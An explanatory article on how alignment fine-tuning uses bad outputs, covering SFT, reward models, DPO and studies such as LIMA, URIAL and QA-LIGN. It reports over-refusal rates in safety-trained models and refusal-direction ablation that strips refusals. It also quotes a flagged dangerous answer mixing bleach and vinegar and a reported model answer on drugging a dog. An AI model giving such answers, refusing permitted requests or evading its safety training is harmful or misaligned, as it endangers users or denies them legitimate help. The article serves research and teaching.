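# Negative examples and the range of outputs in alignment fine-tuning data

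## How fine-tuning uses good and bad outputs

Fine-tuning is a second round of training for a language model. In the first round, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, which developers choose to change how the model behaves. Researchers call this alignment fine-tuning when the goal is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Developers can build the data for it from only good outputs, meaning responses they want from the finished model, or they can include bad outputs too. A negative example is an output that the training process treats as undesired. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs negative examples to behave well, and about how such examples affect it.

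### From predicting text to answering requests

Strictly speaking, a language model is a system for assigning probabilities. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the string "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place, "the" has probability 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the same kind of product, carried through to the last token:

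π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For any prompt, the model assigns some probability to every possible response, including helpful, rude and dangerous ones, and these probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning shifts probability from some responses to others, which makes bad outputs rarer but still possible.

Pretraining alone produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. In an example from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, a base model asked for the capital of France may respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, since quiz questions often come in lists. Web text also contains a lot of falsehood and abuse. Developers filter some of it out, but Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity.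 The bad text that remains isn't labeled as bad, so Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, say that a model first encounters negative examples in the last phase of its training.

Before that phase comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, which turns a base model into one that answers requests. The data are prompts, each with a response for the model to imitate. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

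SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the prompts and responses in the data. A response to which the model gives probability 0.01 contributes 4.6 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3, so training reduces the loss by making the given responses more probable. Only the tokens of the response count; the prompt serves as context. No other response appears in the formula. Since the total is fixed at 1, something must lose probability when the target gains it, but the loss leaves open what that is.

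Preference training comes next in most recipes and introduces bad outputs. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by people or another model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a practical reason for collecting data in this form. It is far easier for both people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

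In the classic version, developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single score, r, for a prompt and response. The scores rest on an older statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength p greater than zero, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert then writes each strength as e to the power r, which lets the scores take any value, and divides top and bottom by the first term. The result is

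P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If one response scores 3 and the other 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first is 0.88. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 0.88, because only the difference matters. To fit the reward model, developers minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. A lead of 2 for the chosen response costs 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected one costs 2.13.

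Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Left alone, this process can drag the model a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty. As Lambert sets it out, training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

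where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the current distribution has moved from that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, and a larger β holds the two closer together. In the usual algorithms a response that scores below expectation loses probability, so reinforcement learning produces its own negative examples as it runs. A newer and simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs directly and dispenses with the separate reward model.

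Fine-tuning datasets have grown a great deal. By Lambert's count, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, was trained with about 10,000 SFT examples and a reward model trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs.

The source of the responses also matters. An output is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a person or another model. In reinforcement learning proper, "on-policy" means output from the model as of its latest update. Lambert notes in the appendix to his book, *Definitions*, that work on preference data uses the word more loosely, to include output from, for example, the instruction-tuned checkpoint where preference training begins. Developers generally want preference pairs to be on-policy in this loose sense. Lambert does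 not require this of SFT data, partly because the SFT loss needs no contrast between responses.

### The output range

A model could answer an everyday question such as "How do I get rid of the mould in my shower?" in many ways. Five of them serve as examples here.

| Place in the range | Response | Why it stands there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | "Mix bleach with vinegar, keep the window shut, and scrub." | The mixture gives off chlorine gas. |
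| Poor | "Leave it. Mould dies off once it turns black." | The claim is false and the mould stays. |
| Mediocre | "Try a bathroom cleaner." | True, but hardly an answer. |
| Good | "Open the window, spray on a mould remover, wait ten minutes, scrub and rinse." | It is safe and it works. |
| Excellent | The same steps, with a warning never to mix cleaning products and the advice to run the fan after showers. | It also prevents an accident and the mould's return. |

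The output range of a prompt is the set of possible responses to it, ordered from worst to best by a stated standard. The standard has to be stated because different standards give different orders. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. That reply to the mould question would rank near the top by harmlessness alone and near the bottom by helpfulness.

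Quality in this sense is separate from variety. A good answer to the mould question might recommend a commercial spray or hydrogen peroxide, or explain how to replace the sealant where the mould has taken root. A dataset of a thousand such answers has a lot of variety but a narrow range of quality, because all of them are good. Repeating the five responses in the table a thousand times would give a wide range of quality with little variety. Bai and colleagues came across this distinction when they had a model revise harmful responses according to written principles. Using more principles did not significantly change the revisions' harmlessness scores. They thought it made the revisions more diverse, though they did not measure this. They valued diversity because it gives later reinforcement learning more kinds of response to try out.

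### Negative by comparison

Ranking the five mould answers from best to worst produces ten preference pairs. (An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked four outputs at a time, producing six pairs.) "Try a bathroom cleaner" appears in four of the ten pairs. It is the rejected response when paired with the good or the excellent answer, and the chosen response when paired with the false or the harmful one. The prompt and the text are the same in all four pairs, so whether an output is a negative example depends on how a particular piece of training data uses it.

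The chosen response in a preference pair can itself be poor. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a widely used dataset, in which the prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, since tomatoes are fruit. The rejected response is "Yes." The chosen one falsely explains that in the US all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies. They add that many chosen answers in such datasets are not very good, but training on them still seems to help as long as the rejected answers are worse. Lambert notes more generally that a model can learn from a ranking even if every response is wrong or every one is right. In some datasets, raters score each response from 1 to 5, and a program then pairs the highest scorer with a randomly chosen lower one, so a response that scored 4 may serve as a negative example because another scored 5.

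The same output can also be a good example for one prompt and a bad example for another. "Paris" is a correct completion of "The capital of France is" but a wrong completion of "The capital of France is not".

Whether an example is negative depends on its output, even when the prompt is harmful. SFT datasets often contain harmful requests, such as how to obtain someone else's social security number, paired with a response that declines and explains why. That response is a good output, and SFT raises its probability in the usual way. A dataset can therefore contain many harmful requests and no negative examples. Negative examples can also be common in a dataset of harmless questions, such as ones about bathroom mould.

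### Four things to do with a bad answer

The simplest way to use a bad output, such as the bleach-and-vinegar answer, is to train the model to give it less probability. Unlikelihood training does this token by token. For a token with probability p, the SFT loss is −log p, while the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), which shrinks as p shrinks. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tried the method on prompts containing a "not", suppressing the answer to the original prompt without the "not". Applied to the mould question, the method makes the dangerous mixture less likely but doesn't teach the model what to say instead. Even so, training of this kind can work better than one might expect. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper, collects several methods that penalise bad outputs without rewarding good ones. In one of them, negative sample reinforcement,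 models trained only on penalties for wrong reasoning matched models trained with standard reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks.

The developer can instead pair the answer with a better one, marking the ventilate-spray-and-rinse answer as chosen and the bleach-and-vinegar answer as rejected. A reward model trained on this preference pair learns to score the safe answer higher, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the pair, so that it favours the safe answer over the dangerous one by a wider margin than the reference model does. Both methods give more guidance than a bare penalty because they favour a particular answer over the rejected one, though this guidance is about how the two answers compare.

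A third approach uses the bad answer as a draft to be corrected. The developer asks a model what is wrong with the draft, and the model writes that bleach and vinegar together release a toxic gas. The developer then asks for a corrected version, and the model writes something like the good answer in the table. Constitutional AI does this in its first stage, then uses SFT to train the model to give the corrected answer to the original question. The SFT data does not include the draft or the critique, although a developer who wants a preference pair can keep the draft as the rejected response.

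Finally, the developer can train the model to imitate the bad answer under a label. The developer writes a marker such as "unsafe answer:" after the mould question and applies the ordinary SFT loss to the bleach-and-vinegar text, which makes the dangerous answer more probable when the marker is present. Other examples pair the same question with safe answers, using either no marker or a different one. The developer then leaves the "unsafe answer:" marker out when the model is in use. The obvious worry is that the model might still give bad answers without it.

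An experiment by Hamdan and Yuret resembles this fourth use, but with separate weights instead of a label. They fitted one base model with two adapters (small sets of additional weights) and trained both with the SFT loss, one on correct answers to school science questions and the other on incorrect answers. To answer a new question, the combined system subtracts the second adapter's log-probability for each option from the first adapter's and picks the option with the highest result. With the base model Mistral-7B, training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the adapter trained on incorrect answers raised it to 81%. Incorrect answers that were nearly right helped most, such as "salt water" for the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt. Even absurd answers, such as "is playing the piano", brought accuracy to about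 70%. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers can have taught the model much science, and suggest that the training brought out knowledge it already had. The system cannot easily write text of its own, so all of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which are very different from the open-ended advice a chatbot gives.

### The question and four answers to it

Experiments suggest different answers to whether a model needs bad outputs in its fine-tuning data to behave well, and how it should use them. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that attempts to steer models with the SFT loss alone, without negative examples, failed, and calls the negative examples it used with DPO critical to its method. Pan and colleagues, also using DPO, held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in the results. The two findings are compatible,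 since a model might need bad outputs to contrast with good ones even if it matters little how bad they are. But they suggest different ways for a developer to spend a limited budget.

Four views are in play:

- Good outputs are enough, and effort spent on collecting bad ones would do more if it went into making the good ones better.
- A model learns from the contrast, so training has to set good and bad outputs against each other or at least push the bad ones down.
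- Bad outputs are worth most as drafts, because criticising and rewriting them yields good outputs aimed at the mistakes that a model really makes.
- A model may safely imitate bad outputs, and can learn something from doing so, as long as a label ties them to a context that ordinary users never supply.

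## What base, helpful-only and safety-trained models each supply

Developers need bad outputs to train a model against, revise or label. People can write these outputs, but recent datasets are so large that language models usually do it. The choice of model largely determines which part of the output range the data covers. Developers can use base models, safety-trained models or helpful-only models. Safety-trained models, such as ordinary commercial chatbots, have learned to decline harmful requests. Helpful-only models are trained to comply with requests, without being trained to decline any.

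### Base models write a mixture

Base models can refuse harmful instructions even though they learned from web text and have had no safety training, so they are not always a source of bad outputs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat version of each. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless ones.

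Some of these refusals may be copied from ChatGPT, because Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were released after it and their pretraining text may contain its refusals. But LLaMA 1's web text is older than ChatGPT, and that model also declined about half the instructions, in short, blunt sentences unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. One commenter on the post suggests a simpler reason. The prompts label the speaker as an assistant, and assistants in ordinary text often refuse harmful orders. Another commenter adds that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The wording around the instruction matters. In a test reported in the same discussion, the older base model Pythia 12B declined 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only user and assistant labels, and 100% when it opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant.

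Kissane and colleagues also computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, which they called the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the base models' activations made the models decline more than 88% of harmful instructions. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen and Gemma but did not work on LLaMA 1. In Qwen and Gemma, at least, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already formed.

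The other 52% of responses are not necessarily harmful, because the count depends only on how a response opens and so misses refusals in unusual words. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Pythia often wrote nonsense. A developer who samples a base model for rejected responses will therefore get some harmful answers, some refusals and a lot of junk, and will have to sort them.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 22 tasks that have many right answers and that a program can check, such as naming a prime number or a make and model of car, drawing 100 completions from each model. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, fewer than 20% of the base models' completions were valid, compared with more than 70% for instruction-tuned models. But the instruction-tuned models kept giving the same answers. The table shows how many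 different valid answers a model produced in 100 attempts, averaged over three model families.

| Prompt | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Base models produce more varied outputs, but a developer needs examples in the prompt to make use of that variety. This variety is not the same as a range of quality. In these tests, a completion is invalid if it fails the task, and most such failures are nothing like the bleach-and-vinegar answer to the mould question. Off-topic text used as a rejected response probably teaches a model little except to stay on topic.

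### The supply problem

Suppose a developer wants one model to write a bad draft, criticise it and rewrite it, as in Constitutional AI. A safety-trained model can follow the instructions to criticise and rewrite, but it rarely writes the bad draft and may refuse to judge one. A base model will write the bad draft but is poor at following the other two instructions. If so, neither can do the whole job, and the developer needs a helpful-only model, which follows instructions and has not learned to decline.

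Safety-trained models produce few bad drafts. At a refusal rate of 90%, a thousand harmful prompts yield at most a hundred, probably on the prompts whose harm was hardest to spot. A model that doesn't refuse produces far more. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1 8B, which its maker had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. That model gave unsafe answers to 81% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, the collection from which Kissane and colleagues took their instructions.

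Safety-trained models are the better source of one kind of bad output, the refusal of a reasonable request, because they produce it more often. Dineen and colleagues found that Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused 19% of harmless questions chosen to provoke needless refusals, while the uncensored version refused 1%. A developer who wants to train away excessive caution can therefore get negative examples from an ordinary chatbot.

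The claim that safety-trained models refuse to judge harmful text has weaker support. Dineen and colleagues give it as their reason for using the uncensored model as both the starting point and the judge. They turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, such as whether a reply contains slurs. The judge's answers supply the reward for reinforcement learning, so the method would fail if the judge refused to assess harmful drafts. But they report no trial with a safety-trained judge, and other researchers use such judges routinely. For example, in *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of responses from 1 to 5. Refusal seems to depend on the model and on the wording of the request.

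QA-LIGN worked fairly well. After 100 training steps, the model gave unsafe answers to 18.7% of attacks across six test sets, compared with 34.9% after 100 steps of DPO and 18.4% after 800. But the QA-LIGN model writes a draft, a critique and a revision, and the test counted only the revision. The model was still writing harmful drafts when training stopped.

Sorensen and colleagues measured how well base models follow instructions using IFEval, a test of precise instructions that a program can check. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.30 as a base model and 0.79 after instruction tuning, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.44 and 0.81, and Qwen3 14B scored 0.73 and 0.87. The discussion under Kissane and colleagues' post suggests a reason for Qwen's high base score. The developers of Qwen2, an earlier version, reported that its pretraining data included instruction data. Current base models may therefore already be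 partway to instruction-tuned ones, which would make the supply problem smaller.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *ITERALIGN*, tested this more directly by having models revise their own bad answers. GPT-3.5-turbo identified the bad answers, and GPT-4 wrote principles that those answers had broken. The model under training then revised each answer with those principles in its prompt and was trained on the revisions with SFT. Chen and colleagues call every starting model a "base model", including Llama-2-chat and Vicuna, which were already fine-tuned, but they also tried Llama 2, which is a base model in the strict sense. GPT-3.5-turbo found no bad answers after revision, which Chen and colleagues credit to in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from the prompt alone.

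This evidence against the premise is not very strong. GPT-4 had already done the difficult part of the criticism, and GPT-3.5-turbo only had to judge whether the language was positive or negative. When tested on choosing the better of two answers, Llama 2 7B's harmlessness score rose from 62% to 78% after training on the revisions made with one set of prompts. (The paper also reports an overall score of 81% for this model with another set, and uses it to claim an advantage over Meta's own chat training. That figure is probably a mistake, because three of the four category scores behind it are below 70%.) Human raters saw less improvement in the true base model. They found 7.5% of Llama 2 13B's answers satisfactory before the procedure and 10% after it, while Llama-2-chat went from 28% to 56% and Vicuna from 29% to 44%. The base model may have written poor revisions, or it may have needed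 more than a few corrected answers to become a usable assistant.

### The helpful-only compromise

A helpful-only model avoids most of these difficulties. It can follow an instruction to find fault with a draft, and it has no training that would stop it from writing or reading the draft. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reproduced Constitutional AI with open software, it looked for a chat model that followed instructions, "preferably with no alignment baked in" (*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, 2024). It chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 because the model was small, did well on benchmarks against much larger models, followed instructions and had few guardrails.

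Even this model's revisions tended to open with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the prompt to get rid of them. Some of its critiques also missed plain violations of the principles, so although a helpful-only model of this size is a better critic than most base models, it is not dependable.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in the OpenAI study *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, suggest using a larger helpful-only model to write sample responses at every level of quality. They also used one to grade responses, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

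Removing refusal training does not guarantee bad outputs. The helpful-only preference data that Mu and colleagues describe contains no unsafe requests, so training on it does not teach a model to comply with them, and refusals learned in pretraining may remain. They combine safety and usefulness in an F1 score, an average that falls sharply if either part is low. Their baseline trained for helpfulness scored 95.8 out of 100, so both parts must have been about 92 or higher. The uncensored Llama gave unsafe answers to only 41% of the prompts in another collection, ALERT. Developers who want a steady supply of bad outputs usually have to instruct the model to produce them.

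### Asking for worse answers

*RLCD* (2023) generates pairs of answers from an unaligned model by using two versions of each prompt, one that steers the model towards a quality such as harmlessness and one that steers it away. It labels the answer to the first version as preferred without checking it, then trains a reward model on the pairs. The developer needs neither a stronger model nor human raters. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that the "good" answer is not always better than the "bad" one, because models misunderstand instructions and sampling is random. It therefore adds a step in which the model scores its own answers. This problem matters most for base models, which are the most likely to ignore the steering.

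Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, turned to prompting because they found the bad end missing from existing data. They scored the pairs in a widely used Anthropic dataset with a reward model. Only about 25% of pairs differed by more than one point, and fewer than 0.5% differed by more than five. Their method, NEAT, tells the Llama 3 8B base model to act as "a helpless and harmful chatbot" while training is under way. A reward model scores the new answers together with those already in the dataset, so a bad answer does not count as bad merely because the prompt asked for it. The training loss is

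loss = L_SFT + α × L_ranking − β × L_penalty

L_SFT raises the probability of the highest-scoring answer. L_ranking grows when the model assigns a higher probability to a lower-scoring answer than to a higher-scoring one. L_penalty is the ordinary SFT loss on the worst answer, and because of the minus sign, training makes this answer less probable. The constants α and β weight the last two terms.

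On test prompts, the average reward was −4.96 for SFT, −4.05 for DPO, −3.91 for RRHF (an earlier ranking method) and −3.43 for NEAT, which prompts for worse answers. When Qiao and colleagues added a prompt for good answers, the score rose to −2.56. This gain of 0.87 is larger than the 0.48 between RRHF and NEAT, so asking for better answers helped more than asking for worse ones, at least in this experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging 30 test cases, preferred the version with both prompts to plain NEAT by 27 to 1. The reward scores favor NEAT somewhat, since it trains on a reward model's scores and SFT does not.

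Mu and colleagues define bad responses more specifically than prompts like these do. They break the desired behaviour into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and write rules that sort combinations of these statements into ideal, less good and unacceptable. For a request that a model should decline, they might rank an ideal refusal first, then two refusals with randomly chosen faults, such as a judgmental tone or an irrelevant remark, and finally a response with the forbidden content. For a request that the model should fulfil, such as the mould question, they rank a refusal last.

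These graded responses do not serve as text to imitate. Mu and colleagues use them to set the weights in a reward function:

total reward = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_rm is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness. Each φ is a feature, such as the probability, according to a grading model, that one of the statements is true, and each w is that feature's weight. The resulting model scored 97.1 on the combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The method needs an accurate grading model, and average grading accuracy was 44% for the smallest model tested and 94% for the largest.

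With written grades, the developer knows why each response is bad, which a generic "harmful chatbot" prompt cannot ensure. But the grades cover only faults that someone thought of. Dineen and colleagues acknowledge that a fault can go unpenalised if none of their 167 questions covers it.

### The model's own samples against better text

Some methods don't need a model that produces bad answers on purpose. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduces SPIN, which starts from an SFT dataset of human answers. The model answers the same prompts, and is then trained to distinguish its own earlier answers from the human ones and to write more like the humans. This repeats with the improved model, so the negative examples get better as the model does. The process converges only when the model's distribution matches that of the human data, which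 limits the model to the quality of the human answers.

SPIN treats all of the model's own answers as negative examples, even good ones. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, tried to remove these false negatives. They drew 32 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and used an embedding model to measure how similar each was to the dataset's target answer. They discarded the most similar answers and used some of the rest as rejected responses in DPO. A stricter filter let fewer good answers through, but it also left more answers that were irrelevant or too obviously bad to teach much. Keeping the least similar 25% worked well on two general chat datasets, while keeping the least similar 75% worked well on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

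With prompts from the UltraChat dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 5.90 on MT-Bench, which rates chat quality out of 10. One round of SPIN raised that score to 6.55, while DPO on ordinary preference pairs raised it to 6.64. Self-Contrast reached 6.75 with one rejected answer per prompt, 6.88 with eight, and 6.87 with sixteen.

Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why extra negatives help and why the help runs out. They assume that good answers to a prompt resemble each other while bad ones differ widely. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the spread in what good and bad answers contribute to a training update, and ρ the correlation between the two. They define

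λ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and argue that one good answer, set against an unlimited number of bad ones, can give as accurate an update as about 1 / (1 − λ) ordinary pairs. If the contributions of bad answers vary three times as much as those of good ones, and the two are uncorrelated, λ is 0.9 and the limit is ten pairs. The assumption suits arithmetic, where every good answer reaches the same number. It suits the mould question less well, since good answers to that can differ widely.

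Neither method reliably supplies answers at the harmful end of the range. The rejected answers come from a model that has already been through SFT, so they mostly contain its ordinary mistakes. That may be an advantage for a developer who wants better everyday answers.

### When the good and bad answers have different authors

SPIN and Self-Contrast, like many preference datasets, take the chosen response from one source and the rejected response from another. This creates a confound, because a model trained on these pairs may learn to recognize the source of a response instead of what makes it better.

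A recent dataset shows how large the overlap between an answer's source and its label can be. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) spent about a year collecting answers that fit a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts put questions to several language models, marked the unacceptable answers and wrote or approved better ones, producing 5,386 preference pairs. Experts wrote the chosen answer in 4,899 pairs (91%), and models wrote every rejected answer. A learner that could recognise the experts' prose by its length, vocabulary or layout would rank 91% of the pairs correctly, or about 95% if it guessed on the rest, without learning anything about ethics.

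The true separation is probably less clean. Sencar and colleagues note that answers classed as human-written may include lightly edited model text. A language model also tidied the grammar and formatting of the finished answers, and another step machine-translated the data. But the tidying could leave its own patterns in the chosen answers.

Their training results neither confirm the problem nor rule it out. Adding about 2,800 of the curated answers to the SFT data helped a great deal, with experts preferring the new model in 51% of judgments and the old one in 14%. When the preference pairs were added as well, experts preferred the resulting model in 28% of judgments and the one without them in 21%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.166). Confounded pairs could explain the small gain, but the new pairs were also a small part of about 195,000, and the three judges seldom agreed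 on this comparison. Length, an obvious clue to authorship, does not seem to explain the result, since both curated models averaged about 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline.

To test pairings of this kind, Wang and colleagues trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only where the responses came from. In some runs, GPT-4o, a larger open model or a human wrote the chosen response, and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In another, the model wrote both, and a reward model picked the best and worst of its attempts. This last setup left the models least vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Models did worst when the chosen responses came from a stronger source. When that source was GPT-4o, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple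 linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned surface style.

Bad labels might also explain the failure, since nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in each pair. Wang and colleagues also ran a version in which a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool written by several models. This did better than pairing by author, but still worse than having one model write every response. Poor labels may account for part of the damage, but mixed authorship seems to account for some of it too.

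SPIN and Self-Contrast, however, improved chat scores with exactly the pairing that Wang and colleagues warn against. The difference may lie in the goal. When the target answers are clear and well organised, a model learns much of what the developer wanted by learning to write like their author, but learning to sound like GPT-4o doesn't teach it when to decline. The same confound affects QA-LIGN's DPO baseline, which paired answers from Meta's safety-trained Llama with rejected answers from the uncensored version. Part of QA-LIGN's lead after 100 steps may therefore come from weak pairs rather than a weakness of DPO.

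The simplest way to avoid a difference in authorship is to have one model write both the good and bad answers, as RLCD does, or to pair a model's draft with its own revision. But the instructions can still make the answers differ in unintended ways. A model told to play a harmful chatbot may write in a sneering tone that its ordinary mistakes lack, and training could then suppress the tone and leave the mistakes.

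## The view that good outputs are enough

A developer who trains only on good outputs doesn't have to find a model to write bad ones, or worry about who wrote which half of a pair. The argument that good outputs are enough is that a base model can already produce every answer in the mould table, including the excellent one, because its pretraining text contains cleaning advice, warnings about bleach and polite refusals. Fine-tuning only has to make the excellent kind of answer the usual one. On this view, a modest number of good examples shows the model which manner to adopt, and examples of the manners to avoid would add little.

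### A thousand good answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a little SFT should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts, each with one response, and used no preference pairs or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and they wrote 200 themselves. They made the prompts varied but kept the responses uniform in style, for instance by dropping Stack Exchange answers written in the first person.

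Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading chatbots of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 examples.

Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that the quality and variety of the training examples made the difference. ChatGPT graded the model's answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, and training on varied questions worked better than training only on "how to" questions. Using up to sixteen times as many examples of the same kind did not help.

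The evidence on safety is thinner. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were at all toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a response that at least partly refused and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one failure, a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues found that such failures were more likely when the bad intent was implicit, and they concede that an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Thirteen good refusals helped a lot, but nobody tested whether fixing the remaining failures would take more refusals or bad answers to contrast with the good ones.

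### Three good answers and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for evidence of the hypothesis in the models' token probabilities. They had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 prompts, then checked where the base model ranked each token of those answers. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models' choices mostly matched on facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about the smallest dog breed, and differed mainly on greetings, connecting words and cautious wording, such as "However" and "cannot".

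This count somewhat understates what fine-tuning does, because at each step the base model sees everything the chat model has written so far. Once an answer begins "I cannot", a base model can easily continue the refusal, but it might never have started one, so in safety cases a few tokens can decide the whole response.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens in front of the user's question. The prompt describes a helpful and careful assistant and gives three questions with carefully styled answers. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer is a sympathetic refusal that suggests going to the authorities. OpenAI models graded the results from 1 to 5.

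| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Base model, three plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Prompted with URIAL's three examples, the base Mistral 7B model scored higher on safety than the developer's fine-tuned version, 4.92 against 4.75. None of the examples shows a bad answer. The base model could evidently behave much better than it did by default, and a few good answers with a description were enough to make it do so.

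In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) removed even more from the training data by fine-tuning base models on responses alone, without the instructions. The models still followed instructions, and human raters accepted 90% of the answers from Gemma 2 9B. When the training responses included refusals that explained a safety policy, the models declined unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on complete pairs. They had never seen the requests that the refusals answered, so they must have learned to recognise unsafe requests in pretraining. The models did lose some precision. With one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the individual requirements in a set of detailed prompts, compared with 77% after ordinary instruction tuning.

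### Abilities and habits

Later work has made the hypothesis look less general. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on standardised benchmarks instead of having a chatbot rate their helpfulness. Performance grew as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, so each doubling of the data multiplied performance by about the same factor. Models could also learn to use new knowledge after pretraining. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". LIMA's plateau may therefore reflect the style of answers more than skill at hard tasks.

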